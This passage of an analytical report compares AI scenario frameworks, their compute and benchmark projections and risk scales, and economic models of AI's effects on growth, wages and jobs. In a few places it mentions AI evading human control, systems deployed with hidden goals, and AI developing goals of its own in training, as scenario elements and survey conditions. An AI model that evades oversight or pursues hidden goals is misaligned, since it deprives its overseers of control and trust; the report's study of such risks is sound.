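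Comparisons of AI with people are easy to explain to a minister and don't depend on any single test, but they leave open which people and which tasks. Most people can't program, so AI could match "most people" at programming long before it could replace a software team. The Office doesn't give a weighted list of cognitive tasks, so two readers could agree on what AI can do in 2030 and still disagree on whether it matches people at "most" cognitive tasks.

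The score also leaves out the reason for a slowdown. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1, but in Slow Burn developers run into limits on computing power, data and current designs, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Progress could resume quickly if the conflict ended, whereas overcoming the limits of current designs might require a scientific breakthrough.

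### Projecting compute and test scores

The Centre for Future Generations attached two yearly series to its storylines, one for the size of the largest training run and one for a score of how well AI does AI research. The training-run series starts from an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 3, which the Centre treats as the largest run completed in 2024. Each scenario has a yearly growth factor and a slowdown factor. The slowdown factor is included because power, chips, data and communication delays between data centres should make further growth harder.

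| | Growth factor | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The result depends on how the two factors combine. Suppose that the slowdown factor multiplies the growth factor again every year after the first. With growth factor g and slowdown factor d, compute n years after 2024 is then:

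C = 4.6 × 10²⁶ × gⁿ × d^(n(n−1)/2)

In Take-off, compute grows 3.5-fold in 2025, 3.15-fold in 2026, 2.84-fold in 2027 and so on. On this assumption, the slowest and fastest scenarios look like this:

| Year | Plateau (operations) | Take-off (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
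| 2029 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

In Plateau, the growth factor falls below 1 in 2028, so the largest training run of each year gets smaller. By 2030, it is barely larger than Grok 3's. This could describe an industry that has given up on giant models, but it is odd for a factor meant to represent slower growth.

If the slowdown instead applies only to the part of the growth factor above 1, runs never shrink. Plateau then reaches 1.1 × 10²⁸ in 2030, about 20 times more than under the first assumption, and Take-off reaches 2.9 × 10²⁹. The gap between the two scenarios in 2030 is about 330-fold under the first assumption and 28-fold under the second. Readers who want to reuse the growth factors first need to settle which assumption applies.

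The storylines don't follow the rule closely either. In Plateau, the leading company starts a training run in early 2027 with five times the compute of any public model. In Take-off, the flagship models of summer 2028 have used more than 10²⁹ operations. Even if compute grew 3.5-fold every year without slowing, it would reach only 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2028. Part of the gap may arise because the story's figure includes a great deal of training after the initial run, some of it by AI researchers.

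Training compute seems to be growing faster than in any of the scenarios. The Centre takes its upper limit for 2030, 10²⁹ operations, from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which put recent growth at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold for leading language models. Fivefold annual growth from the 2024 baseline would give 2.9 × 10²⁹ in 2028, close to the Take-off story and far above the Take-off rule. That would also exceed Epoch's estimate of what is feasible by 2030, so the trend may not last that long. Still, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025. In the Take-off calculation above, compute grows about 108-fold over those five years.

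Compute is also only part of what drives progress. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued from 2024 to 2030, better methods alone would equal a 512-fold increase in compute, more than the 380-fold growth in Take-off. The Centre accepts that compute and capability can diverge, partly because of efficiency. But a reader who sees only the compute graph could easily conclude that Plateau has far less progress than its storyline describes.

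For its second series, the Centre uses RE-Bench, a METR test of seven machine learning research problems. A score of 0 matches the solution the AI starts with, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre adds about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in fast ones, and expects the test to saturate at around 1.7. In Take-off, the score is 1.21 in 2025, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus, so it would reach about 1.7 in 2027 or 2028. If a gradual scenario kept adding 0.05 to 0.1 a year, it would end at 1.05 to 1.35 in 2030, so AI would beat the reference solution even with slow progress.

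The scores are meant to track the Centre's parameter for automated AI research, which requires at least a threefold speed-up. But no score on the test's seven problems obviously corresponds to that speed-up. Researchers also have to choose which problems to work on and wait for computing time, and an AI could do very well on the test without speeding up either.

### Risk as a driver

On the Government Office for Science's scale for security, a 1 means that AI often acts in ways nobody intended and evades human control, and severe malfunctions and malicious use are widespread. A 5 means that AI acts as intended and people can understand its reasoning, but some malicious use remains because preventing all of it would be impossible.

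The Office treats security separately from capability, so it can describe worlds such as Open Frontier, where weak AI does a lot of damage, and Augmented Growth, where more capable AI is safer. It thinks that cyberattacks, misuse of AI's scientific abilities, loss of control and human dependence on AI could all cause significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability.

However, putting AI that escapes control and AI that criminals misuse on a single scale combines problems with different solutions. Restricting who can download a model would help against criminals, but it would do little in Take-Off, where the danger comes from hidden goals in systems that governments and companies chose to deploy. Fixing the score in advance also makes the scenarios less useful to people trying to improve that score. For example, Take-Off assumes poor security, so a safety agency could not use it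 to learn whether mandatory testing would prevent accidents. The agency would have to work out which events in the story led to the poor security and whether testing would have changed them.

The Centre uses separate yes-or-no parameters for alignment with developers' goals and for guardrails against misuse. It counts guardrails in closed models and biological design tools as adequate if they can prevent misuse that would cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage, or a change of more than 3 percent in election outcomes.

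Numbers like these make disagreements easier to spot, but some are strange. Together, the first two thresholds equate a death with $100,000 of damage, far less than governments usually assume when they evaluate safety rules. A yes-or-no parameter also can't distinguish $99 billion of damage from none.

The bigger problem is that the amount of damage is a poor measure of whether safeguards worked. In the Centre's Take-off story, terrorists use a version of an AI model without guardrails to plan an attack with an engineered virus. A laboratory synthesises the DNA without screening the order, and the group releases the virus at an international airport. Intelligence agencies notice just in time, flights stop, and a few people die. The death toll is far below a million because of good intelligence work and some luck, even though the model's safeguards had completely failed.

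AI companies set another kind of threshold, based on what a model can do before anyone has misused it. Their published policies require stronger protections, or a pause, once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The Government Office for Science notes that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 because they could substantially raise the risk of severe misuse. The Centre considered a parameter for a leading company crossing such a threshold without the required protections, but dropped it as an upstream factor, partly because it was unsure whether the company would stop.

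### Risk as an outcome

Hobbs and colleagues' trajectories describe only what AI can do and include no scale for risk, so others have to work out the dangers. The trajectories were used in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The OECD says they "contributed empirical foresight" to that assessment, in a summary alongside its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Hobbs and colleagues discussed their work with the report's writing team, and Bengio was one of their nine interviewees, so similar views in their work and the report are not independent confirmation.

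This division of labour lets researchers study hacking, biological weapons and loss of control against the same four trajectories, and disagree about safeguards without reopening the argument about capability. Climate researchers similarly add the damage from warming to a pathway afterwards.

But the trajectories omit much of what determines the risk. If AI can finish month-long software projects, the risk depends heavily on whether three companies run it behind monitoring systems or anyone can download it. Two analysts could start from the same OECD trajectory, make opposite assumptions about access, and reach opposite conclusions. The four trajectories also don't necessarily run from safest to most dangerous, as a quick reader might assume. There are good reasons why the British set puts a fairly dangerous future at its lowest level of capability.

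### An early attempt to rate both

Before most of these sets existed, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to use experts' views of risk directly in building scenarios. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including take-off speed, the spread of the technology, competition between developers and methods of control. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, 47 in total by their count. They calculated 15,116,544 possible combinations, although that figure matches 46 conditions, not 47.

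Kilian and colleagues then asked experts to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect security and stability. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. The sample came from AI companies, universities, groups that study AI risk, and the forums and conferences where people discuss it. They acknowledge a strong Western bias. People who attend conferences on existential risk are probably more worried about AI than other experts.

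| | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| General AI in under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| General AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| General AI in over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Fast take-off | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled take-off | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Moderate, competitive take-off | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Slow take-off | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The likelihoods are ratings, not probabilities. The three periods for general AI cover every date on which it could arrive, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but the ratings add up to 1.51. The table is more useful as a ranking: respondents thought a fast take-off would have the greatest impact but was less likely than a moderate one. The dates now look outdated compared with the Metaculus median of about 2033.

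Kilian and colleagues combined conditions in pairs and averaged their likelihood and impact. Averaging is a questionable way to measure risk because an impossible catastrophe, with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 0, would score 0.5, the same as a moderate event with an impact and likelihood of 0.5. Multiplying the two values would give scores of 0 and 0.25 respectively.

They also found two clusters of conditions whose ratings rose and fell together. Four conditions linked the clusters: general failures of AI systems, AI pursuing the wrong goal, AI developing a goal of its own during training, and the arrival of general AI in 20 to 40 years. They then grouped the millions of combinations into scenarios with a standard clustering algorithm, in which the analyst chooses the number of groups.

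The clusters show which conditions respondents associate with each other, but not whether one causes another. Some of the correlations are also hard to interpret because Kilian and colleagues compared whole dimensions by averaging the ratings of their conditions, so a single score for take-off mixes the ratings for fast and slow. The averaged scores for the dominant class of risk and the dominant technical risk had a correlation of 0.994. Respondents who tend to give high ratings to everything would help produce a correlation that high.

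### Saturated tests and real harm

Critics have two good reasons to distrust numbers for capability. One is that AI keeps reaching the top of the tests. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI has done so on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test made of tasks on which earlier models had done badly, and that AI now masters new tests faster than old ones. The scenario parameters have the same weakness. RE-Bench can't measure further progress in the Take-off scenario. The OECD's indicators end at human level, so Hobbs and colleagues can only write "more than 5" for superintelligence. Their task lengths end at "more than 1 month", so computer use gets the same value whether progress continues or accelerates, the two futures a government would most want to tell apart.

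The other reason is that a high score may not change much outside the test. On precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations, graders rated the output of leading AI systems in 2025 as at least as good as a professional's 47.6 percent of the time. But much of a job consists of working out what the task is, so this doesn't mean AI could do nearly half of those people's jobs. Trials with programmers gave conflicting results. In one, developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company completed tasks at a 26 percent higher rate with AI assistants. In another, experienced developers took about 20 percent longer with AI in their own area of expertise, though they believed it had made them faster. Those trials used tools that are now out of date, but they show that test scores and practical gains don't always rise together.

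Harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a target with weak defences. In Slow Burn, defenders keep up with hackers because they use AI too, which a measure of the model's hacking skill alone would not show.

Scenario builders limit how much they rely on benchmarks and trends. The Government Office for Science describes METR's task lengths as a useful signal of progress in areas where answers are easy to check, but treats them as one source among many, and its more capable futures also rest on expert judgement. Hobbs and colleagues use trends to make their narratives concrete, not to generate them. The Centre regards the differences between its scenarios as more informative than any single value, and calls its RE-Bench figures "demonstrative only".

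Those are fair replies to anyone who thinks the scenarios are really extrapolations, but they are weaker as a defense of the numbers. If the value for 2030 isn't meant literally, readers have to rely on the differences between scenarios, and the differences in compute can change more than tenfold depending on how someone applies the slowdown factor. The written descriptions are more robust. "AI completes a month-long software project with little supervision" will still mean something after every current test has saturated, and people can check it by giving AI such projects.

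The British and Centre approaches represent harm better than a capability trajectory alone, because they at least allow scenarios in which capable AI is safe or weak AI is dangerous. But neither has a measure that is both precise and early. The security scale is vague, and by the time misuse has caused $100 billion of damage, the decisions the parameter was meant to inform will be long past.

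## How are scenarios turned into figures for growth, wages and jobs?

Economists use models to convert a scenario's assumptions about AI, such as that it can complete month-long projects, into figures for output, wages and employment, which a finance ministry can use to forecast income tax. The most detailed recent model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers the United States up to 2030. It has three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme change), without assigned probabilities.

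The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Korinek and colleagues say that the views are their own, and they took comments from many outside economists. But they also used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and one of their starting values comes from data on how people use Claude at work. Anthropic's public website *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions.

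### From tasks to output

The model treats the economy as a huge collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts. Each single performance of a task, for instance one contract review, is an "instance". Total output is:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, yᵢ is how much of instance i the economy produces, ωᵢ is the share of spending that went to it before AI, and Σ sums over all instances. The constant σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that tasks largely depend on each other. For example, faster contract reviews don't help much if nobody can build the factory the contract is for.

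Workers or capital can perform each instance:

yᵢ = A × α_L × ℓᵢ + α_K × kᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the labour and kᵢ the capital used, α_L and α_K are how productive each is at that task, and A is the stock of ideas. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. AI can augment a worker, who then gets more done, or automate the instance, so that capital does it. Automation can also lead to new tasks for people. Five quantities describe all this:

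- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by the wages paid for them.
- d is diffusion, the share of the instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI.
- a is the gain per instance, as a logarithm. A value of 0.45 makes the work e^0.45, or 1.57, times as productive.
- ψ is the share of AI use that automates rather than augments.
- ρ is the number of new tasks for people per automated task.

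AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of American workers. Builders, cooks and drivers feel its effects only indirectly. The gain in overall productivity is then approximately:

productivity gain ≈ s_L × m × d × a

s_L is the labour share, 0.6 before AI. In the substantial scenario in 2030 this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The automation share ψ doesn't appear, because the saving is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. It matters a great deal for who receives the money.

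### How workers and owners of capital divide the gain

Automated work needs data centres and other capital. If the economy can't build them quickly, their owners can charge more, and that takes part of the gain away from wages. Let w, r, s and y be the log changes, compared with a world without AI, in the average wage, the rental rate of capital, the labour share and output per worker. The first-order solution is:

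r ≈ [m × d × a + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ) × a) × ψ × m × d / s_K] / (ε + σ / s_L)

w ≈ m × d × a − (s_K / s_L) × r

s ≈ −(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × ψ × m × d × a − (1 − σ) × (s_K / s_L) × r

y = w − s

s_K is capital's share of income before AI, 0.4. The elasticity of capital supply, ε, is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate, and Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. The equation for s has three parts. Automation moves wages to capital, the remaining human tasks become relatively more valuable, and a higher rental rate pushes income back towards capital.

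With the substantial scenario's values, including ψ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.25, the equations give r = 0.045, w = 0.024, s = −0.062 and y = 0.086. Output therefore rises by about 9 percent and the average wage by about 2 percent. The exact solution, which includes unemployment, gives increases of 8.3 percent for output and 2.1 percent for the average wage.

A smaller gain per task can lower the average wage. If a were 0.2 instead of 0.45 and nothing else changed, w would be about −0.006, so the average wage would fall slightly. AI that is only a little cheaper than people replaces them in just as many tasks but creates much less wealth. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

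### A small example

The averages hide what happens to the workers AI competes with, which is easier to see in a much smaller economy. Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal weight, 60 in offices and 40 physical, with one worker on each. Each worker produces one unit. With σ = 0.5 the production function simplifies to:

Y = 10,000 / Σ(1/yᵢ)

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 tasks, 60 of them office tasks, and each worker produces one unit of one task. Output is 100 and everyone earns 1. AI then takes over 30 office tasks and produces two units of each. The 30 displaced workers know only office work, so they move into the other 30 office tasks, where workers now also produce two units of each. The 40 non-office tasks stay at one unit each. Output rises to 10,000 / (30/2 + 30/2 + 40/1), or about 143.

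In a competitive market, workers earn what one more unit of their task adds to output, which here is (Y/100)² / yᵢ². Office workers now earn 1.43² / 4 = 0.51 and physical workers earn 2.04. Office work has become plentiful, while physical work is as scarce as before and limits total output.

| | Before AI | AI arrives, nobody can switch | Workers switch freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 143 | 156 |
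| Office wage | 1 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Physical wage | 1 | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| Income of AI's owners | 0 | 31 | 37 |

If workers can switch freely, 17 of them leave office work, everyone earns 20 percent more than before, and output is higher still. How much automation harms workers therefore depends heavily on how long switching takes.

### Displaced workers and new ideas

Workers switch occupations slowly between now and 2030. In the full model, the number of jobs that other occupations would offer once everything had adjusted rises by y − σ × w, which is about 0.074 in the substantial scenario. There would then be nearly 8 percent more jobs outside cognitive work and 4.6 percent fewer within it.

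Korinek and colleagues simulate the move month by month. Cognitive wages don't drop at once to the level at which firms would employ everyone. They close half of the gap each year, and firms lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. The laid-off workers look for jobs, but with a handicap:

search for other jobs = U_N + μ × U_C

U_N and U_C are the unemployed from other and from cognitive occupations. The discount μ is 0.17 in normal times, estimated from how often unemployed Americans switch between the two groups when they find work. Hires then depend on search and vacancies:

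H = χ × S × v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

H is hires, S is search, v is vacancies, and χ (0.76) and ι (1.27) are constants fitted to the American labour market. Unemployment rises by the number of people who quit or lose their jobs and falls by the number hired. Each month, growing occupations advertise only a fraction θ of the jobs they need to fill.

AI raises growth through new ideas too, but very little:

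growth of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

R is research spending, ν is a constant, λ is 1, and φ − 1 is −2.86, which is negative because new ideas get harder to find. AI raises GDP but doesn't change the share spent on research, so R rises. In the extreme scenario, R is about 30 percent higher in 2030, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but by 2030 the stock has risen by only 0.6 percent.

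That number is small partly because better AI doesn't speed up AI research in this model, so the model can't produce the take-off found in stories such as *AI 2027*. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has to account for this by setting a higher a or m. Korinek and colleagues accept that their innovation effect is probably a lower bound.

### The three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates of m (0.14) and d (0.10). The estimate of m is based on the tasks for which people use Claude, and the estimate of d is based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

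| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks, m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per instance, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share, ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task, ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount, μ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs advertised each month, θ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Today AI does 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent, of the economy's work. By 2030 that share rises to 4, 12 or 30 percent, from nearly triple today's level in the modest scenario to about 21 times in the extreme one. Because the model uses only the product of m and d, very capable AI that few firms use gives the same result as weaker AI that most firms use, provided the other values match. Users can therefore explore a future in which AGI arrives early but spreads slowly, which the British government's scenarios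 don't include.

The last row works against the others. Employers outside cognitive work advertise jobs fastest in the extreme scenario, which limits unemployment somewhat.

These are the results for the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
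| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

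In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in 1999, the peak of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. But unemployment barely rises, so someone who looked only at the unemployment rate could easily miss that this scenario was under way.

The average wage in the extreme scenario is misleading because it covers only people with jobs. Total labour income, with the unemployed counted at zero, is 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that nothing in the model makes such a transfer happen, and that most workers displaced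 in the past didn't get one.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked each person about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random, and used only the answers about 2030 in the model. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, how much people would use it, whether it would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The model calculated economic outcomes from each person's answers; respondents weren't asked to predict GDP.

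The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 (m = 0.44) but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Across respondents, the median GDP is 8.6 percent higher than without AI and the median unemployment rate is 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The answers of the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The survey had no questions on new tasks, capital supply, wage rigidity or how fast firms advertise jobs, so Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for all four. The question on time savings was about today's AI, but the answers are used for 2030. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed.

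Workers in cognitive occupations said that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their working hours, while the list of eight tasks implies 71 percent of cognitive work. Using 27 percent would make m about 0.17, below its value in the modest scenario. Workers may underestimate how exposed their jobs are to AI, or the eight tasks may be a poor sample of office work.

### Capital, wages and what the model leaves out

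Two numbers that don't differ between the scenarios have a large effect on the results. One is ε, the elasticity of capital supply. These are the extreme scenario's results when only ε changes:

| ε | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

Whether the average worker gains or loses from the same AI depends on how fast the country can build data centres and other capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors worldwide finance computing capacity, which can be built within a year or two. That timescale is reasonable for chips but perhaps optimistic for power stations.

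In a harsher mix, AI's capability and use match the substantial scenario, but the automation share, new tasks and search discount take their extreme values, and ε is 1. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gains. This seems more worrying than the extreme scenario, because little would be left over to make the transfer politically easy.

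The other number, ξ, is how rigid wages are. The gap between the actual cognitive wage and the one at which firms would hire everyone shrinks by the factor ξ each year, so at 0 wages adjust at once and at 0.9 the gap takes about seven years to halve. Again for the extreme scenario:

| ξ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
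| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

Cognitive workers lose either way, through lower pay or unemployment. Economists disagree on the value of ξ, so the headline figure of 17.9 percent is much less certain than it looks.

The model also leaves out government responses, recessions, financial crises and AI catastrophes. It ignores the job losses that follow when unemployed people spend less, which could make the extreme scenario considerably worse. It assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage, and that displaced workers who become electricians earn an electrician's full wage immediately. It also assumes that robots don't improve, which is the main reason the scenarios stop in 2030. Much better robots would remove the protection that physical jobs provide in all three scenarios, along with the 34 percent wage rise in the extreme one.

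### A model in which investment drives AI

Korinek and colleagues assume a path for AI and calculate its effects on the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also includes the economy's effects on AI. It is an integrated assessment model, the type that climate researchers use.

GATE has three modules, which form a loop:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms.
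2. More effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and run more "digital workers" on each.
3. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that this avoids having to guess how competitive the AI market will be. The model covers only two extremes for displaced workers, who either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave work for good. It is therefore much less useful than the Anthropic model for studying unemployment.

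It projects much faster growth during automation, at 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent a year. Output doubles in 12 years at 6 percent annual growth and in about 18 months at 60 percent. Investment in computing can exceed 10 percent of world GDP, roughly 50 times its level in early 2025, while returns from AI are still small, because the planner anticipates larger returns later.

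Epoch AI warns against taking these figures literally. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI, about $20 trillion a year. One reason is that software in GATE can eventually replace people at every task without robots. But GATE includes no progress in other technologies, which makes growth too slow. An optional add-on makes investors uncertain about whether AI will pay off, which leads to more moderate paths.

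GATE's documentation describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, not as what Epoch AI expects, and as more useful for general patterns than for specific numbers. The model is also hard to check because it has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and the solution method becomes unreliable for some of them. In a review, the economist Ben Golub called some of its assumptions about costs controversial but thought that writing them down gives people a starting point for argument. That seems the right way to use GATE, since it shows that strong feedback between investment and automation could make growth explosive, but not that the feedback is that strong.

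### Fixing capability and varying diffusion

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes two scenarios discussed at a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran with the University of Virginia in December 2025. Both assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can technically do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. They differ only in how fast societies adopt it.

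In "baseline diffusion", many countries restrict AI and protect jobs. Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision slow the use of AI in services, and safety standards hold back robots. In 2027 investors lose faith in optimistic projections, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. In "runaway diffusion", AI agents help spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with no employees.

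About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups. They first discussed what would happen if governments did nothing new, and then how governments might respond. The note contains no figures for growth or unemployment. What it adds are effects that the Anthropic model omits:

- Under runaway diffusion, people who lose their jobs default on loans, which weakens banks.
- Tax revenue falls as wages shrink, just as welfare spending rises. Countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad have the most trouble making up the loss.
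- Prices could go either way, because automation raises supply while job losses reduce what households spend.
- Under baseline diffusion, licences and unions protect older workers, so the young lose more jobs.

Despite its name, the baseline diffusion scenario isn't a middle estimate. It takes its timeline for AI from the heads of leading AI companies, and that timeline is much faster than the median economic forecast. The scenarios also don't fully separate out the effects of policy. Participants in the first session assumed no policy changes, but baseline diffusion already includes new restrictions on AI. An official couldn't use it to measure the effects of those restrictions, although comparing it with runaway diffusion gives a rough idea.

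The three designs aren't fully independent. Korinek helped organise the IMF workshop, and Epoch AI thanks both Korinek and Jones for comments on GATE. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes earlier scenario work in which Korinek compared ordinary automation with transformative AI arriving in 5 or 20 years.

### Why many economists expect much smaller effects

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. The modest scenario is close to the low end, with a GDP gain only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and similar to the OECD's. The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Over four years that comes to roughly 0.4 to 3.2 percent. The substantial scenario resembles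 what banks and consultancies forecast in 2023, and the extreme one is far above those forecasts.

Much of this disagreement is about three numbers, m, d and a. Acemoglu, like the productivity formula above, multiplies the share of work AI does by the saving on each piece. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, m rises 2.5-fold, d 3-fold and a 2.7-fold, which together make the productivity gain 20 times larger. Moderate disagreements about each number can therefore lead to very different estimates. Some of the gap also comes from comparing different measures. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by 3.1 percent but GDP rises by 8.3 percent, because firms also add capital.

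The sceptics' case begins with the small savings AI now makes on a small share of work. Korinek and colleagues point out that measured use of AI has grown rapidly, and that the gains they start from are only about a quarter of those estimated from conversations with Claude. Whether the saving on each task will also grow is an assumption, and in the modest scenario it stays fixed. Some evidence suggests that savings are already large. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate that the time AI currently saves is worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 percent of GDP. But saved time becomes output only if people use it productively, so this isn't a measure of growth.

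**Bottlenecks.** Output depends on the tasks AI can't do. Participants at the IMF workshop pointed to electricity, coordination within firms and work that needs a person physically present. This argument is strong in the long run, but it doesn't by itself imply small effects by 2030. Cognitive work accounts for about 37 percent of spending in the Anthropic model. If it became free and unlimited while everything else stayed fixed, the production function would give output 1 / (1 − 0.374), or 1.6 times what it was. The extreme scenario's 32 percent gain is well under that limit, so bottlenecks still allow a wide range of forecasts. They would matter more if σ were below 0.5, and economists' estimates of σ range from below 1 to above it.

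Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but would spread more slowly than people think. The NPR article, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), also reports that factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and that AI experts generally expect faster adoption than economists do. The counterargument is that people have adopted language models unusually quickly, and that capable agents could do some of their own installation. Adoption by firms has been less impressive so far. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, most of them for only a few tasks.

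Even if AI automates research, each discovery may take more effort than the last. Growth would explode if the feedback from better AI outweighed these diminishing returns, and settle down if it didn't. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible but not inevitable. Nobody has settled this with data, and the Anthropic model does not address the question.

If investors expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would rise in advance. Real interest rates showed little sign of this at the time of the workshop in late 2025. But that is evidence only of what investors believed then, and they have no better record than anyone else of predicting unprecedented change.

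Economists who expect small effects can still think governments should pay attention to AI. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Acemoglu was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for research into AI's effects and for safeguards. The letter described a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

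The economic data don't yet show which side is right. AI has so far had fairly small effects on the American labour market as a whole. This is consistent with both the modest scenario and the early months of the extreme one, because almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.

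## Could AI research share one scenario framework, as climate research does?

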